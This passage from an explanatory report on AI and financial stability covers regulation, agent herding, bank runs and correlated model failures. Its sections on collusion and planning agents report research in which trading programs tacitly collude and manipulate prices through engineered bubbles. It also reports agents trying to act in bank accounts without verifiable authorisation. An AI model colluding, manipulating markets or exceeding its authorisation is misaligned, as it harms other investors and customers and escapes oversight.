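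British officials have warned that existing financial rules may not suit AI agents. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, as saying, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." She also thought it unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything an agent does. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, warned of a possible gap between an AI's decisions and the people the regulator can hold responsible for them.

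This looks like policy drift, but the evidence is incomplete. The old rules did not cover swaps because swaps fitted no legal category, whereas a share purchase made by an AI agent still fits an existing one. Organisations have also tried to blame their software and failed. A Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada, which had argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch data protection regulator rejected a similar defence from the tax authority, whose scoring system had wrongly marked thousands of people as suspected fraudsters.

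The law still holds firms responsible, but that responsibility has limited effect. Reed and colleagues think regulators will struggle to impose heavy penalties for isolated failures if a firm had reasonable safeguards in place. They also describe a perverse incentive for firms to monitor their agents less, because close monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against a firm, while a firm that barely monitors its agents can plead ignorance. If many firms monitor less for this reason, regulators will lack the information they need to spot a problem that the firms share.

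Banking Exchange cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI. This figure doesn't measure how much control firms have given their agents. A bank with one agent that sorts documents counts as much as a bank whose agents move millions of pounds, and Banking Exchange notes that many current uses are in lower-risk areas.

Firms have also begun to accept AI agents that their customers use. In 2025 the American broker Alpaca released software that lets an AI assistant trade in a customer's account, and Visa and Mastercard announced services that let an agent pay with a customer's card. A bank has much less chance to test a customer's agent than one it is considering buying.

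Some insurers are moving in the other direction and starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Many other policies do not mention AI, so insurers may be covering losses they have never priced. Trout fears a sudden correction like the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, large building projects stalled because banks would not lend without it, and the government had to step in.

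Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, although he did the research before he joined. His evidence suggests a difference from derivatives. Before 2008 AIG sold huge amounts of protection with little in reserve, whereas insurers are now reducing their cover for a risk they don't understand. That is prudent for each insurer, but it leaves the losses with firms that may be unable to bear them. A firm may not realise it has lost its cover if the exclusion is one of many clauses in a renewed policy.

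### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of the European delay have a good practical argument. Companies can follow technical standards to show that they comply with the AI Act, but those standards were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also lists delays in naming national authorities and the bodies that test products. A company trying to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the law required. EDRi replies that the EU should have provided guidance and staff instead of reopening the law. That is a fair criticism of the preceding two years, but it would not have helped a company with a few weeks left to comply.

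The complaint about a patchwork of state laws also has some merit. A small company may be unable to follow fifty sets of rules, and a good federal law would protect people in states that have no AI laws. But Congress could replace state AI laws with a federal law that imposes real duties, just as it could have given swaps legal certainty without leaving dealers unregulated.

Early rules can also be bad. Reed and colleagues, who want to extend regulation to more of the companies that supply AI, complain that the AI Act's detailed procedures encourage box-ticking. A human who approves an agent's every action without reading it adds cost but no safety. Uniform rules might even add to systemic risk if they pushed every bank towards the same few approved products. Most of the rules that governments have relaxed were meant to protect individuals from individual systems, so relaxing them does not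 necessarily make the financial system more fragile.

These arguments justify a later start and simpler duties, but they are much weaker support for the European exemption for systems sold before the deadline. Late standards are a reason to give companies more time, but not to exempt an unchanged product from the rules for years after the standards exist.

### What drew attention, and what did not

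| AI change | Nearest derivatives change | State in late 2026 | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay for high-risk AI | CFTC swaps exemption, 1993 | In force since July | Contested by campaigners and some legislators |
| Federal attack on state AI laws | Override of state gambling laws, 2000 | Litigation and draft bills | Heavily contested |
| Colorado's narrower law | Moratorium on new swaps rules, 1998 | Signed, due to start in January 2027 | Contested |
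| SEC proposal on predictive software | GAO's unadopted advice, 1994 | Withdrawn in June 2025 | Mainly specialists |
| Bank guidance on model risk | OCC letters | Revised | Mainly specialists |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | Step-by-step OCC permissions | Running since October | Announced openly |
| Agents under rules written for humans | Swaps under Glass-Steagall | Spreading | Discussed by regulators |
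| Insurers' AI exclusions | No close match | Beginning | Little outside the industry |

The public has argued mostly about discrimination, fundamental rights and the power of the states, and much less about the changes that bear most directly on systemic risk, such as the spread of agents and the withdrawal of insurance. Public debate over the American bankruptcy reform of 2005 was also mostly about something other than systemic risk. But regulators have noticed the spread of agents, just as they noticed the growth of swaps.

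No official body appears to have assessed the combined effect of these changes. EDRi says that the European Commission did not provide a robust impact assessment even for its own AI amendments, which came in one of ten packages to simplify EU law that it has proposed since February 2025, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. EDRi did examine how some of the changes interact, and warned that the separate treatment of machinery and the narrower definition of a safety component could together leave more industrial AI outside the high-risk rules. However, it was concerned with people's rights and safety at work and did not examine financial stability. Paech compares the general direction of policy in Brussels, Washington and the American states, but does not estimate how much risk the changes have added.

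The US government did order one review that covers many laws. The president told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, written after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case in late April, notes that the department had still not published the Commerce list. The order directed officials to find laws that burden AI companies too much, so the review would not look for risks that the laws leave uncovered.

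## What happens when many AI agents trade or move money at once?

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, does little trading on its own so far. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said this in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Human traders agree, though they have an interest in the answer. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. But simpler programs have traded for decades and contributed to several crashes, and researchers have begun to test newer AI in artificial markets.

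Trouble could start in four ways. Agents might herd, all buying or selling at once. Their sales might push a price low enough to force further sales. Agents that learn by trial and error might find ways to profit together at other investors' expense without communicating. And the traders who normally stand ready to buy might all stop, leaving the market without liquidity, the ability to sell something without moving its price much.

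### How a small fall becomes a large one

The best-known kind of herding is copying. A trader who sees ten others sell may decide that they know something and sell too, whatever her own research suggests. Programs can also move together without watching one another, because they react to the same information in the same way. In February 2024 the American taxi app Lyft made a typing error in its results, and its shares jumped 67% almost instantly. Meng and Chen (2026) use this example in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* to illustrate how algorithms that respond similarly can turn a small error into a large price move.

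Herding does more damage when a falling price makes investors sell. Many funds have a rule to sell an investment once it has lost a certain amount, either to protect their clients or because a lender wants its money back. Suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same shares, and each £1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.5%. Bad news then lowers the price by 1%.

If the funds set their triggers at falls of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%, only the first fund sells. Its sale takes the total fall to 1.5%, which does not reach the second fund's trigger. If all ten funds set their triggers at 1%, they all sell. Their sales cut the price by another 5%, so the total fall is 6%.

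None of the ten managers would see this danger by studying their own fund. Each would estimate that selling £1 billion costs 0.5%, which is true if nobody else sells. They could end up with the same trigger without consulting one another if each asked the same AI model for a sensible limit.

Different triggers help much less against a big shock, as the table shows (it adds percentages for simplicity).

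| Fall caused by the news | Final fall with triggers from 1% to 10% | Final fall with all triggers at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 8% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 10% |

Different triggers also stop helping if buyers disappear. Suppose the dealers who usually buy from the funds become nervous and cut back, so that each £1 billion sold now lowers the price by 1%. The news takes 1% off the price, which triggers the first fund's sale and takes the fall to 2%. That triggers the second fund's sale, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is 11% lower. The funds would have done no worse with identical triggers. Cutting back is prudent for each dealer, and it is realistic. Meng and Chen cite research showing that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, provide less liquidity when prices are volatile.

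### What simpler programs did in 1987, 2007 and 2010

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall ever. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a formula that told them to sell more as prices fell. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that they managed $60–90 billion of shares this way and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling. But countries with little portfolio insurance also had crashes that month, so the formulas probably made the fall worse but did not cause it alone.

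In August 2007, some quantitative funds, which pick shares by statistical rules, turned out to hold much the same positions. When some of them sold, prices moved against the others, which then had to sell too. The funds lost heavily within days, while the main share indexes at first showed little sign of trouble.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour. American regulators later found that an investment firm had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of share index futures at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many buyers then withdrew, and some shares briefly changed hands for a cent.

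In all three cases people had written the rules and could read them afterwards. Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that this will hold for AI agents in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole. He argues that agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to predict what an agent will do or even to put its decision rule into human terms. The paper describes a scenario to prepare for and offers no evidence that agents already trade this way.

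### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

Kohli, an independent researcher, has simulated a market in which AI assistants manage money for ordinary clients. Each assistant assesses 20 assets, checks the client's risk and trades. The simulated prices start from 33 years of real returns on American shares and then respond to the assistants' orders. Some assistants cut their clients' holdings when prices become volatile, and others halve them once a client has lost more than 15%.

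The assistants largely agree with one another. Kohli calculates that, at today's concentration of AI chatbots, the assistants' opinions would vary about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients use them. In the simulation, spreading clients across more providers changed the worst market-wide sell-offs by only 0.2%. Combining varied selling rules, staged selling and limits on the agents' part in trading reduced those sell-offs by 63%, at no measurable cost to the clients.

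Kohli's explanation is that investors who share an opinion usually move money from one stock to another. They crowd into particular stocks, much as in August 2007, but remain invested. Investors who share a selling rule, by contrast, all reduce their holdings at once, as in 1987.

The simulation also compared these assistants with older automated advisers that acted on the same opinions but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. The worst sell-offs were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the always-on assistants. Kohli estimates that the 2020 crash would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper if such assistants had managed 10% of the market. That estimate depends on assumptions about how many assistants follow selling rules and how far their orders move prices, and nobody has measured either for agents of this kind.

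### Do language models follow the crowd?

Federal Reserve researchers Hansen and Lee (2025) directly tested whether large language models herd by repeating an experiment that others had run on finance professionals. Each participant receives a private, imperfect hint about an asset's value, sees how earlier participants traded, and then decides how to trade. Participants herd if they disregard their hint and follow the others.

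*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises the results. The models followed their own hint 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. Information cascades, in which one trader after another follows the crowd, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's. Hansen and Lee could still get the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit, since following the crowd is sometimes profitable.

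This is good evidence that language models copy less than people do, but each participant in the experiment had a separate hint. If ten real agents run on one model and read the same news, all ten will make the same trade even if each relies on its own judgement. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' readings of market mood had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same research found that language models' forecasts extrapolated from recent returns about three times as strongly as people's forecasts did, which could lead many agents to buy after a rise and sell after a fall. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reports that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more in a crisis.

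Other laboratory markets have produced mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models usually kept prices close to an asset's real value in a type of experiment where people tend to create bubbles. The models also finished with more similar portfolio values than people did, a sign that they had used similar strategies. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found human-like biases and bubbles among AI traders. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which put six agents in a market for fifty rounds, found that different models speculate very differently.

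Because the results vary so much, a regulator could not safely assume that AI traders will be either calmer or wilder than people. *Dissecting AI Trading* found that changing the agents' instructions could steady them, and it proposes that regulators use such "cognitive guardrails" in real markets. A single guardrail for every firm might itself cause herding, though, if it made all the agents stop buying at the same moment.

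### Collusion without communication

Collusion normally requires a secret agreement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, investigated whether trading programs could reach the same result without one. In their simulated market, a few speculators know something about an asset's value, and other investors trade for unrelated reasons. The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program tries orders of different sizes, records the profits and gradually favours the most profitable sizes.

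The programs played the same trading game repeatedly until their behaviour settled. By then they were trading cautiously and earning more than they could have by competing with one another, even though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

A made-up example shows why cautious trading is profitable. Two programs correctly predict that a share priced at £100 will soon be worth £110. Every million shares they buy raises the price by 50p, and both pay the final price. If each buys 5 million shares, the price rises to £105 and each makes £25 million. If one buys 7 million and the other still buys 5 million, the price rises to £106, and the first makes £28 million while the second makes £20 million. If both buy 7 million, the price rises to £107 and each makes only £21 million.

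Dou and colleagues found two reasons why the programs keep their orders small. An earlier version of the paper attributed the outcome to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity". When there is little random trading and most other investors ignore new information, a program can detect from an unusual price that a rival has bought too much. The programs then trade aggressively for a while, which wipes out the rival's gain, and they learn to avoid setting off such price wars. In other conditions, the programs become cautious by mistake. If a large order loses money through bad luck, a program may wrongly learn that large orders are unprofitable and never try one again.

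The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion". He asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. That is a serious difficulty for a prosecutor, who would find no messages to show a court. But other investors lose the same amount whatever the practice is called. The earlier version of the paper also found that prices can become less informative and the market less liquid. Lower liquidity matters most for systemic risk, because each £1 billion of forced sales would then cut prices further.

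Q-learning programs are much simpler than the agents that firms now build on language models, and they need a game that stays the same while they learn it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* studies agents that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this research and features Dou and Goldstein. Their model includes trend followers, who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited funds. The planning agents buy heavily together and push the price too high. Trend followers join in, the agents sell to them, and the price drops. The agents can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low and then buying.

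This would be more dangerous than agents quietly sharing profits, because the agents would create both the bubble and the crash. People have run similar schemes for centuries, usually by spreading rumours or making deals that investigators can later uncover. The model shows that planning agents could profit this way without making a deal, but not that any agent has done so.

### A model that adds the loss of human skill

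Meng and Chen combine herding with two slower processes, one of which is feedback from predictions to reality. If many AI systems predict poor results for a company and sell its shares, the company may have to pay more to borrow, which then worsens its results. When developers retrain the systems on the new data, those data appear to confirm the original prediction.

The other process is the loss of human skill. Fund managers who rely on AI get less practice at judging investments themselves. The AI also looks more accurate than it is, because some of its forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict. And a manager who ignores the AI and does worse than colleagues may be fired, while one who follows it and loses money will be one of many who did.

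The central formula is r = φρβ/λ′, where r is the fraction of each loss that comes back as a further loss. Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ measures how alike their AI systems' signals are, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to real values, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. If r is 0.2, an initial loss of £100 million leads to another £20 million, then £4 million, then £0.8 million, and so on. The total is £100 million divided by 1 − r, or £125 million. Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and so put r between 0.15 and 0.35. At those values of r, AI makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

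Because λ′ is in the formula's denominator, losses grow more when each order moves the price less, which is the reverse of what happens with the ten funds. Meng and Chen call a fall in λ′ an erosion of market depth, yet they define λ′ as the inverse of depth. Their claim that the danger accelerates as AI spreads needs caution because it rests partly on this term.

The data are also weaker than the mathematics. Meng and Chen used 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The average similarity between two managers' portfolios, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in the following six years. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT, so agents built on language models cannot explain the rise. The growth of index funds and of a few giant technology companies could explain some of it, although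 Meng and Chen try to rule this out. Managers report only once a quarter, so the data cannot show what happens during a crash that lasts minutes. For such crashes, Meng and Chen rely on figures from their own model.

In both Meng and Chen's model and Kohli's, ordinary day-to-day volatility gives little warning. This result deserves more confidence because the two models are different. Meng and Chen's theory even predicts that as investors adopt similar AI, markets become calmer in normal times while the worst losses grow. Crockett had said much the same about credit booms.

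Simulated markets can show how a crash could happen and which remedies might weaken the mechanism behind it. They cannot show how likely a crash is, because the researchers choose the number of agents, the rules they follow and how much money other traders have to buy what the agents sell. A real pension fund might stop the fall by buying at low prices, or its managers might panic. Firms also rewrite their agents after losses, and rivals adapt. Nobody can yet check the simulations against a real crash in which AI agents did most of the trading.

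### Agents that move bank deposits

In the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers using nothing more advanced than phones withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Bill Foster, a member of Congress, told American bank regulators in June 2026 that AI agents could have brought it down in seconds, Banking Dive reports. "I don't think that we are prepared for an agentic AI bank run," he said.

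In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Barr warned that AI agents might automatically move customers' money when they notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, leaving banks and regulators little time to respond (Barr, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Even legitimate agents acting for real customers could speed up a run, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

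Time matters because a sound bank can usually raise cash, but not instantly. It has to sell bonds or borrow against its loans, and lenders will want to check the collateral. Agents could cause a run without being faulty. Suppose 200,000 customers each tell an agent to keep their savings safe, and most of the agents treat a 20% fall in a bank's share price as a danger sign. If the price fell that far in one afternoon, those agents could all move their customers' money out of the bank at once, for the same reason that ten funds with the same trigger all sell together.

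Agents might also drain deposits slowly. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that three large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, pay no interest on about $1.6 trillion of deposits. Customers leave the money there largely because they rarely shop around, and an agent could shop around for them. Banks would then earn less and might lend less, but they would have months or years to adjust.

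Several experts think an AI-driven bank run is possible but unlikely for now, because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia (Crosman, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, 2026). Many depositors would first have to give an agent control of their account. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that American banks are also limiting what agents can do, which makes a run harder and incidentally protects the banks' cheap deposits.

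These barriers may not last. Barr said major banks had already caught agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the banks could verify. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders say banks did not build their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer. A bank that cannot tell a real customer's agent from a thief's may block both today, but customers will press it to let their agents in.

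Deposit insurance is a stronger defence. The US government guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households gain nothing by joining a bank run. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual because over 90% of its deposits were above the limit. A company with $20 million in one account has good reason to run, and it may also be keen to let an agent manage its cash. But the agent could spread the money over 80 banks in advance, so that the company would no longer need to run.

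### Warnings from the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve

In October 2025 the Bank of England judged that AI did not yet pose a systemic risk. Eight months later, in a speech titled *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a European Central Bank conference that officials had to ensure "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability". She said the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024. Advances in spring 2026 had surprised officials, and she suspected the pace had picked up again.

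If the length of the tasks doubled every four months, it would have quadrupled between the Bank's statement and Breeden's speech. The tasks involved writing software rather than trading, but their length is a reasonable guide to how long an agent can work without help. The two positions are compatible, since the Bank was describing the present and Breeden was talking about what might come next. Her figures are a reason to review any "not yet" judgement about AI frequently.

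In a 2024 speech called *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents built on neural networks might learn to make shocks worse because they profit from volatile markets. He wanted firms to test such agents thoroughly and keep them within tight risk limits.

Barr's warnings have also become more concrete. In February 2025 he said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). By November 2026 he could point to incidents in bank accounts, though his concerns about trading were still about future risks. Reuters also reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. That figure is a poor measure of worry about agents, because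 respondents also had in mind cyberattacks, the borrowing that pays for AI and a possible fall in AI companies' shares.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

After the 1987 crash, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now stops trading in American shares for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. During a pause, people can check the news and look for buyers. Even a very short pause can help. In May 2010, a futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

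Circuit breakers don't stop price falls smaller than their threshold. When all ten funds share a 1% trigger, the price falls by 6%, which isn't enough to trip a 7% breaker. Kohli's simulation includes a 7% breaker and still produces severe sell-offs. Some traders may sell sooner if they expect a halt. A pause achieves little if the agents restart with the same instructions and nobody has found new buyers. Many markets have no common breaker, including the over-the-counter markets for currencies and most bonds.

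A related idea, slowing down trading, can backfire. When Meng and Chen added speed bumps to their simulation, fast AI traders withdrew, slower ones could not replace them, and the worst losses grew. Selling in stages worked well in Kohli's simulation, perhaps because it spread out the sales without driving away buyers.

A kill switch shuts down a firm's trading program. It would have helped Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 because its staff could not quickly stop a faulty program. EU law already requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

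Kill switches suit a single faulty agent much better than a market full of agents that are each working as intended. Switching off the sellers would stop a fall in prices, but many agents buy and sell within the same minute, and losing the buyers would deepen the fall. If frightened risk managers at many firms used their switches at once, they would cause the loss of liquidity that makes even varied selling triggers fail. An agent stopped halfway through a trade may also leave its firm with a bet it meant to hedge.

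The remedies for deposits are less developed. No exchange stands between a bank and its customers, and a bank that suspends withdrawals may frighten other banks' customers. Barr proposed explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal report *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (信報財經新聞, 2026). If customers had to confirm every large transfer themselves, a run would slow to roughly the speed of those in 2023. A bank would then have hours to respond instead of perhaps minutes, but that would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank.

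The most effective single remedy in Meng and Chen's simulation kept people involved by capping how much weight investors could give to AI, which reduced volatility by 26%. Brunnermeier similarly wants separate markets that preserve a human fallback. Either plan needs people who still know how to trade. In the simulation, investors took about eight years to become dependent on similar AI and more than fifteen to recover their independence. Regulators would therefore have to keep the fallback in regular use long before they needed it.

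## How does reliance on the same AI models tie firms together?

Suppose ten banks each use an AI model to screen payments for fraud, and each bank's model fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, three or more banks have trouble on about 0.011% of days, or roughly once in 24 years. If all the banks use the same model, all ten have trouble on the same 1% of days, which is three or four times a year. A supervisor who checks each bank separately sees a 1% failure rate in both cases.

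The first figure comes from the 120 possible groups of three among ten banks, any one of which fails together on one day in a million. That gives 0.012%, or slightly less after allowing for overlaps between the groups. The table adds two arrangements between the extremes.

| Arrangement | Days when three or more banks fail | Days when all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models that fail independently | 0.011% | Practically never |
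| Ten models, with a tenth of each one's failures from a shared cause | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| Two models, with five banks on each | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| One shared model | 1% | 1% |

The average bank fails equally often in every row, but even a small shared cause makes failures at three or more banks almost ten times as common. Splitting the banks between two models makes all ten fail together a hundred times less often than with one model, although five banks fail together about twice as often as all ten did with one model.

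If one bank's screening stops, its payments are delayed and its customers may be able to use an account elsewhere, but if all ten stop, hardly anyone can make a payment. A model can also keep running and give wrong answers, which staff may take much longer to notice than an outage.

### What firms can share without knowing it

Two banks that use competing AI models may still rent computers from the same cloud provider. If the provider's data centre loses power, both models stop, along with any ordinary software that runs there.

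A bad update to a shared foundation model can also spread faults, because every product that uses the updated model may start giving worse answers on the same day. If the developer withdraws the model, those products stop working until their makers find a replacement.

Many firms use a fine-tuned model, which is a foundation model trained further on narrower material, such as records of past frauds. The extra training leaves much of the original unchanged, so a trick that works on the original may also work on the fine-tuned versions. Correcting the original does not correct those versions, because each is a separate copy that its owner has to update.

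Models that are not built on the same base model can still learn the same error from shared training data. If a widely used fraud database labels a new scam as legitimate, each model trained on it may let that scam through. The error spreads slowly as more developers use the data, and it causes no outage to alert anyone.

In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool that anyone can build into a product for free. The flaw let attackers take over computers running Log4j. Many companies did not know they used it, because a supplier had included it in another product. AI products rely on similar open-source code to load models and pass requests to them, and an attacker who corrupts an update could reach every firm that installs it.

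A bank may struggle to trace these links. Reed and colleagues point out that no company in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the bank, sees all of it, and that commercial secrecy discourages suppliers from sharing what they know. A bank could buy its fraud checks from one company and its customer-service assistant from another without learning that both run on the same model.

Even specialists cannot always tell whether two models are linked. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

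### The London outage of October 2026

Google has a data centre in London that normally draws power from two lines, A and B. On 20 October 2026, line B was disconnected for repairs when a cable fault cut line A at 6:53 a.m. The site had batteries for about five minutes, and a controller should have started diesel generators in that time. But its sensors measured the voltage on line B at a point before the disconnection, where the line was still live, so the controller detected a healthy supply and did not start the generators.

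Google Cloud (2026) reported that the site's standby controller ran identical software, so it failed in the same way. The computers lost power at 7:00. Software then moved their work to neighbouring zones, which Google designs to fail separately, and the sudden demand overloaded them. Some customers' own plans to switch zones also failed, partly because the other zones had too little spare capacity. The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

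Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and Revolut reported problems that morning, according to ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026). Revolut said its customers' money and data were safe. *Großausfall bei Google führt zu Störungen bei Banken* (2026), a German news agency report, linked the outage to disruption elsewhere in Europe, including at the bank ING.

None of this involved a faulty AI model, but the two controllers illustrate the danger on a small scale. The backup was useless against this fault because it was a copy of the original. Another Google outage, in the Netherlands in July, began with a voltage drop that lasted three milliseconds. Google Cloud (2026) reported that it interrupted some of its services for nearly 15 hours.

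### A failed upgrade and a government order

On 12 November 2026 a fault in Microsoft's network took down Exchange Online, which holds the email and calendars of many organisations. Microsoft took more than a day to restore the service, and the outage affected at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). Microsoft traced the fault to an earlier capacity upgrade. The error had stayed hidden until a later change to the network exposed it.

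Some features of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also failed because they needed data from the mailboxes, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*. A bank that had tested only the AI model would have missed this weakness.

The affected firms mostly lost time. The vehicle maker Workhorse postponed a call with investors from Friday to Monday, and the stock exchange operator Euronext warned customers of communication problems. Financial firms that confirm trades by email could not, and some desks telephoned instead, which made extra work for the staff who settle the trades (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026)). Organisations that ran Microsoft's email software on their own machines kept their email. So firms that use closely related software can avoid failing together if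 they run it separately.

When email fails, bank staff can use the telephone, but a bank has no equally simple substitute for a model that checks thousands of payments a minute. After the two outages, the Bank of England said that growing use of AI makes firms more dependent on common suppliers and creates new dependencies.

A government can also cut firms off from a model that still works. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Lawfare reported in October. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. More data centres would not have kept the models available, because the withdrawal had no technical cause.

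Customers could presumably switch to an older Anthropic model or to a competitor's, but a bank that needed two months to test a replacement would have regained access to the original before it finished. A second American supplier might also have been disrupted, since OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It is unclear how much the interruption harmed Anthropic's customers.

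### Different models make similar mistakes

Buying from a different company protects a bank from wrong answers only if the second model makes different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this by looking at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They ignored correct answers because two good models often agree just because both are right.

They first compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.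 A bank that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less protection from using both than it expects.

AI models from competing companies also make similar errors when forecasting events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The result barely changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

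A standard formula treats n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents built on the same model, so ten of them are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or 1.4, independent forecasters. In a simulated market, ten such agents were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone. The formula gives 1.2 for the three competing companies' models, but the two studies used different questions, so the figures do not show that competing companies' models are more alike than agents built on the same model.

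Some of this agreement may come from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases where nearly all of them had chosen the same answer because the question was flawed.

It is also hard to tell whether models all miss a question because they share a flaw or because the question is difficult. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that OpenAI's models did not seem correlated when compared only with one another, because a question they all missed looked hard. The correlation appeared once the comparison included more varied models. The paper concludes that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists". A supervisor who compared only the models that banks have already bought could overlook a correlation for the same reason.

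These studies tested quiz answers and forecasts, often with models older than the ones banks now buy, so their results can't be used to estimate how often two fraud screens would miss the same payment. But they are good evidence against assuming that models from different companies fail independently.

### Why every firm picks the same model

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even without such a disaster, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

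In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. In a simple case, there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks the candidates correctly half the time and at random otherwise. Both firms can instead buy an algorithm that ranks the candidates correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise. The algorithm gives both firms the same list. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

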